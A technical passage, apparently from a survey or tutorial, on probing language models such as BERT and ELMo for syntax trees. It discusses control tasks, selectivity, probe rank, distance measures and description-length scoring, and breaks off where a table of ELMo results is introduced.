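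Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, trained linear probes on RoBERTa for two kinds of task. One probe predicted a word's position in the shortest phrase containing it: at the beginning, inside, at the end, or alone. Another predicted the type of the smallest phrase containing two given words. For *the* and *cat* that is a noun phrase, and for *cat* and *mice* it is the whole sentence. The control for single words gave each word type a random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's version. The control for pairs gave each pair of word types a random label, so *the* and *sold* had the same label wherever they occurred together.

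The single-word probe scored 95.9% with a selectivity of 16.9, and the pair probe scored 84.4% with a selectivity of 59.9. Arps and colleagues note that the pair control is inherently harder because a corpus contains many more pairs of word types than word types, so the pair probe's higher selectivity doesn't make it a much better instrument. Their other baseline supports this reading. RoBERTa beat a BERT with random weights by almost the same margin on the single-word task (27.3 points) and the pair task (26.5 points).

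*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) probed two Pythia language models at 19 training checkpoints. Some probes predicted how often words occur or occur together, and their controls gave random values to single tokens, pairs or triples. The paper scored these probes with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Selectivity exceeded 1 on some of these tasks, which is possible only if the control probe scored below zero. This can happen when the test set contains many pairs or triples that the control probe never saw in training.

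Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity at both model sizes for a word's depth in the dependency tree and for the length of its link. Their probes could read a word's identity from the models' vectors more easily than its place in the tree.

*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a more flexible probe is always less selective. The researchers trained RoBERTa-style models on ten million sentences generated by a probabilistic grammar of English, which have syntactic structure but no coherent meaning. They then probed the models on Penn Treebank sentences, predicting how the depth of nesting changes from one pair of neighbouring words to the next. Their control task assigned each word type a random value of −1, 0 or 1.

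On layer 0, which has no context, the linear probe scored 60.6% accuracy on the real task and 75.8% on the control. By layer 9 the figures were 80.1% and 59.5%, a selectivity of about 20 points. A small neural probe reached slightly higher accuracy, but its selectivity never exceeded 16.2 points. So far, these results agree with Hewitt and Liang's.

The result reversed when Zhao and colleagues probed for the probability that a stretch of words forms a phrase. For the control, they assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to each pair of words that can begin and end a stretch. On stretches of ten words, the linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.51 with the real probabilities and 0.58 with the random numbers. The neural probe's correlations were 0.77 and 0.68. The neural probe memorized more than the linear probe, but its advantage was larger on the real probabilities, apparently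 because they have a form that a linear probe can't fit. Comparing a probe's scores on a real task and a control is therefore informative only if the probe is able to fit both.

### Why random distances make a bad control

Hewitt and Liang's control for heads doesn't give a structural probe usable targets, because the probe needs a distance between every pair of words. In the example above, *cat* attaches to *mice*, *chased* attaches to *the*, and *small* attaches only to itself. No path connects *small* to any other word, so it has no tree distance to them. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that their control tasks "do not define trees", which doesn't matter for a probe that picks each word's head separately.

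Adapting the control for pairs by drawing a random distance for every pair of word types can give the structural probe targets it cannot fit. Suppose the draw gives 1 for *the* and *cat*, 1 for *cat* and *mice*, and 9 for *the* and *mice*. The probe outputs squared distances, so *the* and *mice* would each be one unit from *cat* and at most two units from each other. Their squared distance would be at most 4, so no vectors and no matrix $B$ can produce the 9.

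A probe would fail on this control however good it was at memorizing, so its selectivity would be misleadingly high. The distances also don't describe a tree, because in any tree with links from *cat* to both *the* and *mice*, *the* and *mice* are exactly two apart. In addition, a vocabulary of 10,000 types has about 50 million pairs, and the great majority never occur together in a training sentence, so the probe could not memorize their distances.

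A fair control task for a structural probe should give every sentence a valid tree determined by its word types. The probe should also be able to at least approximate the distances in that tree.

### A published control with random trees

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) met the first of these conditions in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* by generating random trees for their sentences. They trained a structural probe on BERT-large to reproduce the distances in these trees and compared it with one trained on dependency trees from the English Web Treebank.

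They also tested a variant, the orthogonal structural probe, which rotates the vector space and then stretches or shrinks each axis instead of using an unrestricted matrix $B$. Several tasks can share one rotation, each with its own stretching factors. The table gives each probe's DSpr at its best layer.

| Target | Structural probe | Orthogonal probe | Orthogonal probe, trained on eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
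| Dependency distances | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.832 |
| Random-tree distances | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.208 |
| Difference | 0.601 | 0.622 | 0.624 |

Limisiewicz and Mareček report a larger improvement in selectivity, from 0.673 to 0.726. These figures are averages over depths and distances and over several targets, including a word's position in the sentence and its place in WordNet's hierarchy of meanings. For dependency distances alone, the improvement is only about 0.02.

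The random scores come from the training sentences, whereas the dependency scores come from held-out ones. Scoring random trees on the training sentences makes sense because they have nothing to carry over to new sentences, but it also favours memorization. The probe still reached only 0.242 on the random trees. Limisiewicz and Mareček suspect that even this score reflects basic properties of trees more than memory of particular ones. For example, two words that are each linked to a third must be two edges apart.

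Low accuracy on random trees is good evidence that a structural probe can't store thousands of arbitrary trees. It is much weaker evidence about whether the probe can store facts about words. Hewitt and Liang distinguish their controls from experiments that assign random labels to individual examples, because a control task keeps a rule that a probe can learn from word types. Random trees have no such rule. A probe that had memorized that *Wall* usually attaches to *Street*, along with thousands of similar pairs, would do well on real trees, but this wouldn't help it on random ones. It would therefore have high selectivity even though it was a lookup table.

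Later distance probes have also used randomized comparisons. *H-Probes* (2026) trained distance and depth probes on language models' solutions to grade-school maths problems and compared them with shuffled baselines. The best distance correlation in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model was 0.29, which would be hard to interpret without such a baseline.

### A control tree made from word types

A small change makes the random tree depend on word types. This construction is an illustration, not a published test. Each word type gets a random number between 0 and 1. Sorting the words in each sentence by their numbers and linking each word to the next gives a chain, which is a tree. The same word types always produce the same chain.

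Suppose the numbers are 0.31 for *the*, 0.87 for *small*, 0.12 for *cat*, 0.55 for *chased* and 0.70 for *mice*. The control tree for *The small cat chased mice* is then the chain *cat*–*the*–*chased*–*mice*–*small*. The table compares its distances with those in the syntax tree.

| Pair | Syntax tree | Control tree |
|---|---|---|
| the–small | 2 | 3 |
| the–cat | 1 | 1 |
| the–chased | 2 | 1 |
| the–mice | 3 | 2 |
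| small–cat | 1 | 4 |
| small–chased | 2 | 2 |
| small–mice | 3 | 1 |
| cat–chased | 1 | 2 |
| cat–mice | 2 | 3 |
| chased–mice | 1 | 1 |

The experimenter trains one structural probe on each column, using the same vectors, sentences and rank for both, and subtracts the second probe's UUAS from the first's. A single draw of numbers may be unusually easy or hard, so it is worth repeating the control with several draws and averaging the results.

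A structural probe can express this target fairly well. A matrix $B$ with a single row could map each word's vector to that word's random number, placing all the words on a line. The minimum spanning tree of points on a line links each point to the next, so the probe would recover the whole chain and have a UUAS of 100%. Its DSpr on this sentence would be 0.96.

The exact distances are harder to match. *The* and *chased* are one apart here, but they would be two apart if the sentence also contained a word with the number 0.4. The two words alone don't determine the distance between them, so the probe can't bring the training loss down to zero. UUAS and DSpr are therefore better for this comparison than the loss.

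In BERT-large, each row of $B$ has 1,024 entries. If every word type had one fixed vector, a row could store arbitrary numbers for about a thousand types, and the thousand most common English words make up well over half of ordinary text. But a word's vector changes with its context, which makes memorization harder. The control would show how much of this theoretical capacity the probe can use.

Sorting doesn't determine the order of repeated words. In *The cat chased the mice*, both occurrences of *the* have the number 0.31. If the experimenter breaks the tie by the order in the sentence, the chain is *cat*–*the*–*the*–*chased*–*mice*, where the first *the* is next to *cat*. A probe that only has access to word types can't distinguish the two occurrences, so it would have to guess which one links to *cat* and which to *chased*, and would get on average three of the four links right. Excluding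 sentences with repeated words would avoid this, but it would remove most long sentences. It is simpler to keep these sentences and leave links to repeated words out of the score.

Unseen words also lower the maximum achievable score more than they do in tagging, because a link involves two words. If 95% of test tokens are words seen in training, only about 90% of links join two seen words, and an unseen word in the wrong place can break up a link between two seen ones.

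High selectivity on this control would be evidence against the lookup-table explanation, but not against a probe that combines word order with word class. Almost half the links in the Penn Treebank's syntax trees join neighbouring words, so word order helps a lot on the real task. In the control tree for a twenty-word sentence, only about 10% of links join neighbours. A probe that links nearby words would therefore look quite selective without using any tree structure in the vectors. Detecting such a probe requires the baselines from the previous section, or sentences whose correct links do not join nearby words.

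### Does the control measure the probe?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that memorization is part of knowing a language, as in learning words, and that selectivity favors probes that memorize poorly. On this view, the neural probe for heads is better than the bilinear one because it is more accurate, whatever its selectivity. This is reasonable if the goal is to measure how much information the vectors contain, and the paper proposes a replacement, the control function, that fits that goal. But the claim made with the structural probe is about how the network arranges its vectors, and word pairs that the probe memorized from a treebank don't support that claim.

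Li, Cotterell and Sachan (*Probing via Prompting*, 2022) raise a more damaging objection. Hewitt and Liang's argument assumes that only the probe can learn the control task. If so, the probe's control accuracy should stay about the same whichever vectors it is given. Li and colleagues tested this using the control task for part-of-speech tags, first on GPT-2 and then on a GPT-2 with random weights.

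The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two ordinary probes and a method that uses no separate probe. In that method, the experimenter trains a sequence of vectors, places it in front of the sentence, and reads the tag from the model's next-word prediction.

| Method | Trained: tags | Trained: control | Random: tags | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
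| Neural probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods when the model had random weights, so it depends on the vectors as well as the probe. The two tests also give conflicting results for prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model, 19.8, which suggests that it mostly memorizes. But on the random model it is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns very little by itself.

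Hewitt and Liang, by contrast, found random tags easier to learn from the untrained BiLSTM than from ELMo. This is probably because they kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the layer above, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters. A trained word vector makes it easy to recognise the word, which is most of what a control task requires.

Given this objection, control accuracy can't be treated as a property of the probe alone. The objection also weakens comparisons between layers or between models, because a layer can gain selectivity just by making words harder to recognise. The comparison between ELMo's two layers has this weakness, so Hewitt was right to be cautious about it.

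Comparisons between two probes on the same vectors are more reliable. In Li and colleagues' results, the linear probe is more selective than the neural one on the trained model and learns less from the random model, so the two tests agree. The tests disagree only about prompting, which changes the model's computation instead of reading its output. A structural probe only reads frozen vectors, so a control task can still help choose between two versions on the same layer, such as one whose $B$ has 64 rows and one whose $B$ has 1,024.

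## Setting the probe's rank, form and training loss

To train a structural probe, an experimenter must choose how many rows $B$ has, how to compute distances from the transformed vectors, and which errors the training loss penalizes. Researchers have varied each of these choices while keeping the word vectors fixed, and one change of loss raised English UUAS by 11 points.

### What the rank limits

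A probe whose $B$ has $k$ rows measures the difference between two words along only $k$ directions. Hewitt and Manning made $B$ square by default ($k = m$, the length of the word vectors), so training could use every direction.

The number of entries in $B$ overstates how much freedom training has. Rotating all the transformed vectors together leaves every distance unchanged, so many different matrices amount to the same probe. A rotation in $k$ dimensions has $k(k-1)/2$ free parameters, and subtracting them leaves

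$$km - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}.$$

For BERT-large's 1,024-dimensional vectors, a full-rank probe has 1,048,576 entries but only 524,800 free parameters. A rank-64 probe has 65,536 entries and 63,520 free parameters, about an eighth as many free parameters as the full-rank probe.

The rank also limits which trees the probe can produce. At rank 1, all the words lie on a line, so the spanning tree is always a chain. The probe therefore can't recover the tree for *The small cat chased mice*, in which *cat* has three links.

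### How many dimensions a tree needs

If a probe matches the tree distances exactly, two links that share a word, such as *the–cat* and *cat–chased*, meet at a right angle. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because each link has a squared length of 1 and the squared distance from *the* to *chased* is 2.

The same holds for links that don't touch. Take a path of $r$ links and write $e_1, \dots, e_r$ for the steps along it. The squared distance between its ends is

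$$\lVert e_1 + \dots + e_r\rVert^2 = r + 2\sum_{i<j} e_i^\top e_j .$$

For the probe to match tree distances exactly, the squared distance between two words $r$ links apart must equal $r$. Each link is a step of squared length 1, so the dot products between different steps must sum to zero on every path. The two steps of a two-link path are therefore at right angles. On a three-link path, both pairs of neighbouring steps are already at right angles, so the first and last steps must be too. The argument extends to longer paths one link at a time. In a tree, some path runs through any two links, so all the links are at right angles to one another. A sentence of $n$ words has $n-1$ links and therefore needs at least $n-1$ dimensions.

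The earlier layout, with one axis for each link, shows that this many dimensions are also enough. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) proved this for every tree. The table shows the paper's construction for the example sentence, next to a two-dimensional layout.

| Word | Exact distances, four dimensions | Right links only, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
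| chased | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| the | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| small | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| mice | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (2, 0) |

In the flat layout, the four linked pairs have a squared distance of 1 and all the others have 2 or more. The minimum spanning tree is therefore correct, which gives a UUAS of 100%, and the DSpr is 0.98. But the squared distance is 4 instead of 2 for *the–small* and *cat–mice*, and 5 instead of 3 for *the–mice* and *small–mice*. The errors add up to 8, or 4 after shrinking the whole layout to fit better.

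The invented probe from the start, which linked *the* to *small*, had errors of only 2.4. The structural probe's training loss would therefore be lower for that probe than for this one, even though only this one gets the tree right. Recovering the links only requires linked words to be closer than unlinked ones, which takes fewer dimensions than matching every distance.

Coenen and colleagues also considered a version in which every link points in a random direction. In many dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles, so a network could place words this way without reserving an axis for each link. If the links have length 1, two words two links apart have a squared distance of 2 plus twice the cosine of the angle between the links' directions. The spanning tree goes wrong on these two words and the one between them only if the cosine is below −0.5. For random directions, this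 happens about 20% of the time in 4 dimensions, 2% in 16, and roughly once in 100,000 in 64. If BERT's vectors followed this pattern, a probe would find nearly all the links at ranks well below 64.

When Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to layer 16 of BERT-large, the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 for adverbial clauses to about 2.5 for passive auxiliaries and fixed expressions. An exact probe would give 1 for every relation. Yet passive auxiliaries and fixed expressions are among the relations that Vigneaux and colleagues recovered best from BERT-base. A probe can recover a link that is too long if it is still shorter than the competing links.

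### The rank curve

Hewitt and Manning trained probes with different values of $k$ on ELMo and on both sizes of BERT. The UUAS stopped rising at 64 or 128 dimensions. The required rank was about the same for all three models, although BERT-base has 768-dimensional vectors and the other two have 1,024-dimensional ones. They found this curious and left the explanation to later work.

The requirement may come from the trees. Exact distances for a 50-word sentence take 49 dimensions whichever model supplies the vectors, and the training loss rewards exact distances. If this is the explanation, the curve for ten-word sentences should flatten much earlier than the curve for long ones, which is easy to test by plotting them separately. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) found a similar plateau on layer 7 of BERT-base with a different kind of distance, and they suggest in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic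 Spaces* that BERT may instead have an intrinsic syntactic subspace of close to 64 dimensions.

Rank 64 has since become a convention. Vigneaux and colleagues use it for all five of their main models, including GPT-J, which has 4,096-dimensional vectors. By the formula above, a rank-64 probe has 47,136 free parameters on BERT-base and 260,128 on GPT-J, more than five times as many. Hewitt and Manning drew their curve for ELMo and BERT, so it doesn't show that GPT-J's score levels off at 64.

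For any model, the curve shows how many dimensions the probe needs to reach its best accuracy, but not how much a probe of that rank can memorize. The word-type control tree described earlier needs only one row of $B$, so even a probe of very low rank can store facts about many words. Measuring how much the probe can memorize requires training it on a control task at each rank.

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for the smallest number of dimensions $d$ at which probes that predict labels and heads came within five percentage points of the best accuracy. Each probe was a linear projection to $d$ dimensions followed by a small neural network, trained jointly. They used Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for tags and heads. The table gives the number of dimensions each task needed.

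| Vectors | Tags | Tag control | Heads | Head control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | 5 | 256 | 13 | 17 |
| BERT-base layer 4 | 6 | 128 | 13 | 10 |
| BERT-base layer 12 | 10 | 256 | 20 | 11 |

A low rank distinguishes real tags from random ones very well, because a probe with ten dimensions can learn the real tags but has far too few dimensions to learn the random ones. For heads, the random task needs about as few dimensions as the real one, and fewer on BERT. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this control is too easy because it has only three possible rules per word, which their neural network could separate with a non-linear boundary. Even so, a low rank isn't evidence that a probe for heads can memorize little.

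### Control scores against rank for a distance probe

The closest published equivalent for tree distances comes from Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal probe. Many of its stretching factors went to zero during training, so training determined the probe's rank. Limisiewicz and Mareček then added a penalty that pushed more factors to zero, for both dependency trees and random trees. The table gives the number of dimensions left and the DSpr at the best layer of BERT-large.

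| Penalty | Dependency: dimensions | Dependency: DSpr | Random: dimensions | Random: DSpr | Difference in DSpr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 189 | 0.842 | 399 | 0.222 | 0.620 |
| 0.005 | 76 | 0.835 | 116 | 0.208 | 0.627 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 0.784 | 20 | 0.163 | 0.621 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.746 | 13 | 0.155 | 0.591 |

Reducing the probe from 189 dimensions to 76 barely lowers its performance on real trees, which roughly agrees with Hewitt and Manning's plateau. The difference in performance between real and random trees hardly changes until the probe is down to 14 dimensions, and then it shrinks. Limiting the rank therefore made this probe smaller but not more selective.

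This is weaker evidence than a control curve would be, because the two targets had different numbers of dimensions and the random trees don't depend on word types. A curve for the word-type chain, with real and control probes at matched ranks, would address both problems.

The same paper contains a more direct clue about what the dimensions do. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one rotation for eight tasks at layer 16 and counted the axes that pairs of tasks shared. Dependency distances used 126 axes, and distances between word positions used 70. They shared 23, whereas independent random choices from 1,024 axes would share about 9. Dependency distances shared no axes with WordNet distances, which used 131.

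Limisiewicz and Mareček attribute the overlap with word position to relative position often indicating a dependency link. Part of the subspace that a structural probe finds therefore encodes word order, as the cue-based explanation of a high UUAS would predict. Position doesn't account for the other 103 axes, but they could still encode word class instead of trees.

Probing for depth takes far fewer dimensions than probing for distance. Under the strongest penalty, a single dimension gave a correlation of 0.822 with each word's depth in the tree, compared with 0.858 for the unpenalized probe. This is consistent with depth being one number per word.

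### Other ways to limit memorization

Hewitt and Liang compared several ways of restricting a probe on ELMo layer 1. For predicting heads, they lowered the rank of the bilinear probe, or the hidden size of the neural probes, from 1,000 to between 5 and 100. They also tried dropout, weight decay (which penalizes large parameters), training on 10% or 1% of the sentences, and stopping training early.

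A small hidden layer worked best for tags. Cutting it from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the neural probe's accuracy by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Training on fewer sentences also helped, while dropout and early stopping did little.

Predicting syntactic heads was harder. Hidden layers of 50 units improved selectivity while keeping accuracy high, as did the right amount of weight decay. Training on fewer sentences considerably lowered accuracy on real heads. The table compares dropout at a rate of 0.4 with the settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand. MLP-2 is like MLP-1 but has two hidden layers.

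| Probe | Setting | Real heads | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear | Weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP-1 | Dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| MLP-1 | Weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP-2 | Dropout | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| MLP-2 | Hand-picked | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The paper gives two different hand-picked settings for MLP-2, a 50-unit hidden layer in one place and weight decay of 0.1 in another. It also states that the right choice of probe beats dropout in all cases, but dropout makes the bilinear probe more than twice as selective as the hand-picked weight decay does, with accuracy 0.6 points lower. The advice against dropout therefore applies to neural probes. Of the probes tested, the bilinear one is most similar to the structural probe, so dropout on the structural probe's input looks well worth trying.

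Hewitt and Liang conclude that, in general, probes with the usual settings are much larger than they need to be, but not every small probe is selective. A size of 10 worked for tags and 50 worked for heads, and an experimenter could not have predicted from the tagging results which one to use for trees.

### Changing how the probe measures distance

Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal probe can express the same distances as a full-rank structural probe. Any matrix $B$ breaks down into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and a second rotation, and the second rotation doesn't affect distances. On BERT-large, the first rotation has 523,776 free parameters and the stretches have 1,024, for a total of 524,800.

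The orthogonal and ordinary probes also had nearly the same UUAS, at 82.47 and 82.29. The orthogonal form is more convenient because its stretching factors show how many axes the probe uses, and each extra task adds only 1,024 parameters.

A second variant uses the direction of each link as well as its length. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, discusses the idea that the difference between two linked words' vectors might encode their grammatical relation. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) uses this idea in a "Polar Probe", a linear map also trained to make links of the same type parallel and links of different types perpendicular. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that its accuracy on subject-verb links fell more slowly than the structural probe's as more words separated the subject from the verb. They suggest that the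 stricter objective discourages the probe from relying on surface cues.

The polar objective is incompatible with exact tree distances. In *small black cat*, both adjectives have the same relation to *cat*. If their links to *cat* point the same way and have length 1, the two adjectives are at the same point, so the distance between them is zero instead of two.

### A curved distance with the same trees

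White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the matrix $B$ and replaced the squared distance with

$$2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale. This comes from the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a standard way of making a linear method non-linear without adding parameters. They tested it on multilingual BERT in six languages. The UUAS rose in all six, from 57.96 to 62.77 in English and from 48.52 to 56.96 in Tamil. The DSpr fell in English, Finnish and Korean.

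The kernel's higher UUAS doesn't support White and colleagues' conclusion that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, which they tentatively link to the kernel's resemblance to BERT's attention mechanism. For a given $B$, the kernel distance grows whenever the linear probe's distance grows, so both put all pairs of words in the same order and produce the same spanning tree, UUAS and DSpr. The ordinary linear probe would therefore give the same better trees if it used the matrix that White and colleagues trained with the kernel.

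The kernel must therefore have helped by leading training to a different $B$. White and colleagues describe how this could happen. The kernel distance can't exceed 2, and its gradient vanishes for words far apart, so training concentrates on nearby pairs. These pairs determine the links, which would explain why UUAS rose while DSpr, which counts every pair, often didn't.

### Probing in hyperbolic space

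Chen and colleagues moved the probe into hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a full tree grows with its depth. Their probe maps each word vector to 64 dimensions and then into a hyperbolic ball. They train it so that the squared hyperbolic distance between two words matches their distance in the tree. The table compares its UUAS on the Penn Treebank with that of Hewitt and Manning's probe.

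| Vectors | Ordinary distance | Hyperbolic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain positions | 48.9 | 45.7 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 |

The hyperbolic probe gained most at low ranks, on long sentences, and on relations whose words tend to be far apart. Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary probes underestimate BERT's syntax because Euclidean space represents trees poorly. This is true of plain distances, but the structural probe uses squared distances, which can match tree distances exactly in 64 dimensions for any sentence of up to 65 words. Too few dimensions may explain the hyperbolic probe's advantage at rank 8, but this explanation is less convincing at rank 64.

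They also argue that their probe is not a parser, because it scores no better than the ordinary one on the two uninformative baselines. Those baselines are no more conclusive here than in the 2019 experiments, and the main results omit the untrained contextual network. Without that comparison, the extra four points on BERT could come from the vectors or from a probe that is better at learning to parse.

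In an appendix experiment, Chen and colleagues made the probe clearly a parser by putting a GRU, a small recurrent network that reads the whole sentence, between the word vectors and the probe. They trained each probe on distance and depth together. With ordinary distances, the UUAS on ELMo's context-free layer rose from 20.1 to 68.4, because the GRU supplied the context that the vectors lacked. Adding the GRU also changed which model appeared to know more syntax. Without it, BERT-base scored 73.8 and ELMo layer 1 scored 69.8, but with it BERT-base scored 79.3 and ELMo 87.8.

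### The same matrix with a parser's loss

Hall Maudslay and colleagues made an even smaller change, replacing only the training loss and keeping the distance function and the number of parameters. The new loss comes from an established type of parser called a structured perceptron. It is the total predicted distance along the links of the correct tree minus the total along the links of the probe's tree, which is the minimum spanning tree. The loss is zero when the probe's tree is correct.

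With the invented distances given at the start, the correct links add up to 1.2 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 1.1 = 4.1 and the spanning tree's links add up to 3.8, for a loss of 0.3. The trees differ in only one link, so training shortens *the–cat*, lengthens *the–small* and leaves the other eight pairs alone. The flat two-dimensional layout has a loss of zero, so the two losses rank these two probes in opposite orders.

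The experiment used the last layer of multilingual BERT and treebanks in nine languages. The parser's loss gave a higher UUAS in seven of them, including English, where the difference was 11.1 points, but the structural probe had a higher DSpr in all nine.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues attribute the split to the difference between the two training losses. The structural probe has to put all pairs of words in the right order. The parser only has to mark each pair as near or far, and the spanning tree then determines the rest of the structure. To check this, they built each probe's tree, counted the links between words in it, and computed the DSpr from those counts instead of the raw distances. The average difference in DSpr between the structural probe and the parser shrank to 0.0006.

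They tentatively prefer UUAS, because it is well understood and nobody has shown why DSpr matters more. That is sensible if the question is how many links an experimenter can recover. But Hewitt and Manning's strict claim is about every distance, so a matrix that only separates near pairs from far ones doesn't support it. Rebuilding the distances by counting links in the recovered tree doesn't help, because the geometry then comes from the counting rather than the matrix.

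The number of parameters doesn't determine a probe's score. Hall Maudslay and colleagues gained 11 points in English by changing only the loss, and the RBF kernel gained five in English with a matrix of the same size. A probe's size limits what it can learn, while the loss determines which of the available matrices training finds. Equal parameter counts therefore don't show that two probes are equally able to learn to parse. Testing this would require training probes with the parser's loss on the control task and on untrained vectors too.

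### Choosing and reporting a rank

The experimenter should fix the distance formula and the loss first, because the best rank may depend on them. A reasonable next step is to try different values of the rank $k$, doubling from 1 up to the size of the vectors. At each rank, the experimenter trains one probe on the real trees, one on control trees made from word types, and one on vectors from an untrained copy of the network. The experimenter should choose the rank using development sentences, so that the test sentences do not influence the choice.

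Repeating each run from several random starting points is worthwhile. The predicted distances are linear in the matrix $B^\top B$, so at full rank the training problem is convex in that matrix, and every local minimum is global. Limiting the rank removes this guarantee, and two runs can then end at different probes.

A common choice is the smallest rank that scores close to the best. The margin has to be narrow. Hernandez and Andreas allowed five percentage points, which would let a BERT-large probe drop from 82.5 to 77.5, about the same as ELMo layer 1. One point is better for comparing models. If the control score keeps rising after the real score levels off, the extra rows only add capacity to memorize, which is a good reason to stop at the lower rank.

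The rank sweep should cover every model in the comparison, since scores that level off at rank 64 on BERT may not do so on a model with vectors four or five times as long. If two models level off at different ranks, the experimenter can report both at the larger rank and show the curves beside the scores. Along with $k$, a paper should give the vector size, the number of free parameters, the loss, any dropout or weight decay, and both UUAS and DSpr. Readers can then judge whether a two-point difference between models is larger than the differences caused by the probe's settings.

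## Measuring description length instead of accuracy

With a rank sweep, the experimenter has to decide how many extra parameters a gain in accuracy justifies. Minimum description length (MDL) measures both in bits. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a probe by the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who has only the embeddings. The message also has to convey the probe, so a complicated probe needs a longer message than a simple one that predicts equally well.

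In a post explaining the method, Voita (2020) argues for it because an experimenter can tune a probe until it fails one control task without knowing whether the tuned probe suits any other task. Hewitt and Liang had this problem when ten hidden units worked for predicting tags and fifty for predicting heads.

### Sending labels to someone who has the embeddings

Suppose Alice has a treebank's embeddings and the part-of-speech tag of every word, and Bob has only the embeddings. Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If they know nothing about how tags relate to embeddings, she can use the uniform code, which uses log<sub>2</sub> 45 = 5.49 bits for each word's tag because there are 45 possible tags.

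If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives each tag a probability, Alice can use short codewords for likely tags. A tag with probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, which is 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9 and 6.6 bits at 0.01. The total is the cross-entropy loss that classifiers minimise in training, so a probe that predicts well also compresses well. The mutual information between embeddings and labels limits how many bits any probe can save on average.

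But Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, because she trained it on labels he hasn't seen. Voita and Titov give two ways to account for the probe in the description length.

### Paying for the weights

In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. She and Bob agree beforehand on a prior α, a probability distribution over weights. Alice then chooses a second distribution β, which describes how precisely each weight has to be set. The total cost is

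$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The first term is the code length of the weights, measured by how far β departs from the prior (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The second is the average code length of the labels when the weights θ are drawn from β. Training finds the β that minimises the sum.

Under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight that has to equal 1, give or take 0.01, takes about 6.6 bits to describe. A weight that can have any value the prior allows needs no bits. A probe with a million weights can therefore have a short description if only a few of them need precise values. Voita and Titov used a prior that pushes whole units towards zero, so training also prunes the probe, and the architecture that remains can be inspected.

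### Paying for each new portion

In the online code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's form, its random starting point and the training procedure, and they divide the examples into portions. Alice sends the labels of the first portion with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With *K* possible labels and portions ending at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the cost is

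$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights learned from the first $t_i$ examples. Voita and Titov ended their first portion at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the share each time until they reached all of it, which takes ten training runs.

The online code is related to a learning curve, which plots a probe's loss against the number of training examples. The code length for each portion of the data is the portion's size times the height of the curve after training on the earlier portions, so the total approximates the area under the curve. If the embeddings make the labels easy to learn, the curve drops early and the area is small. The online code sums over the whole curve, while Zhang and Bowman's three sample sizes give three points on it.

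The experimenter can also split the total code length into a part for the data and a part for the model. Training the probe on all the data and measuring its loss on the same data gives the code length for a receiver who already knows the weights. Voita treats the rest of the online code length as the model's part.

### What the codes showed on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, with real tags and with a random tag for each word type. They used a neural network probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which Hewitt and Liang had found to be poorly selective. The table gives accuracy in percent and code lengths in kilobits (thousands of bits).

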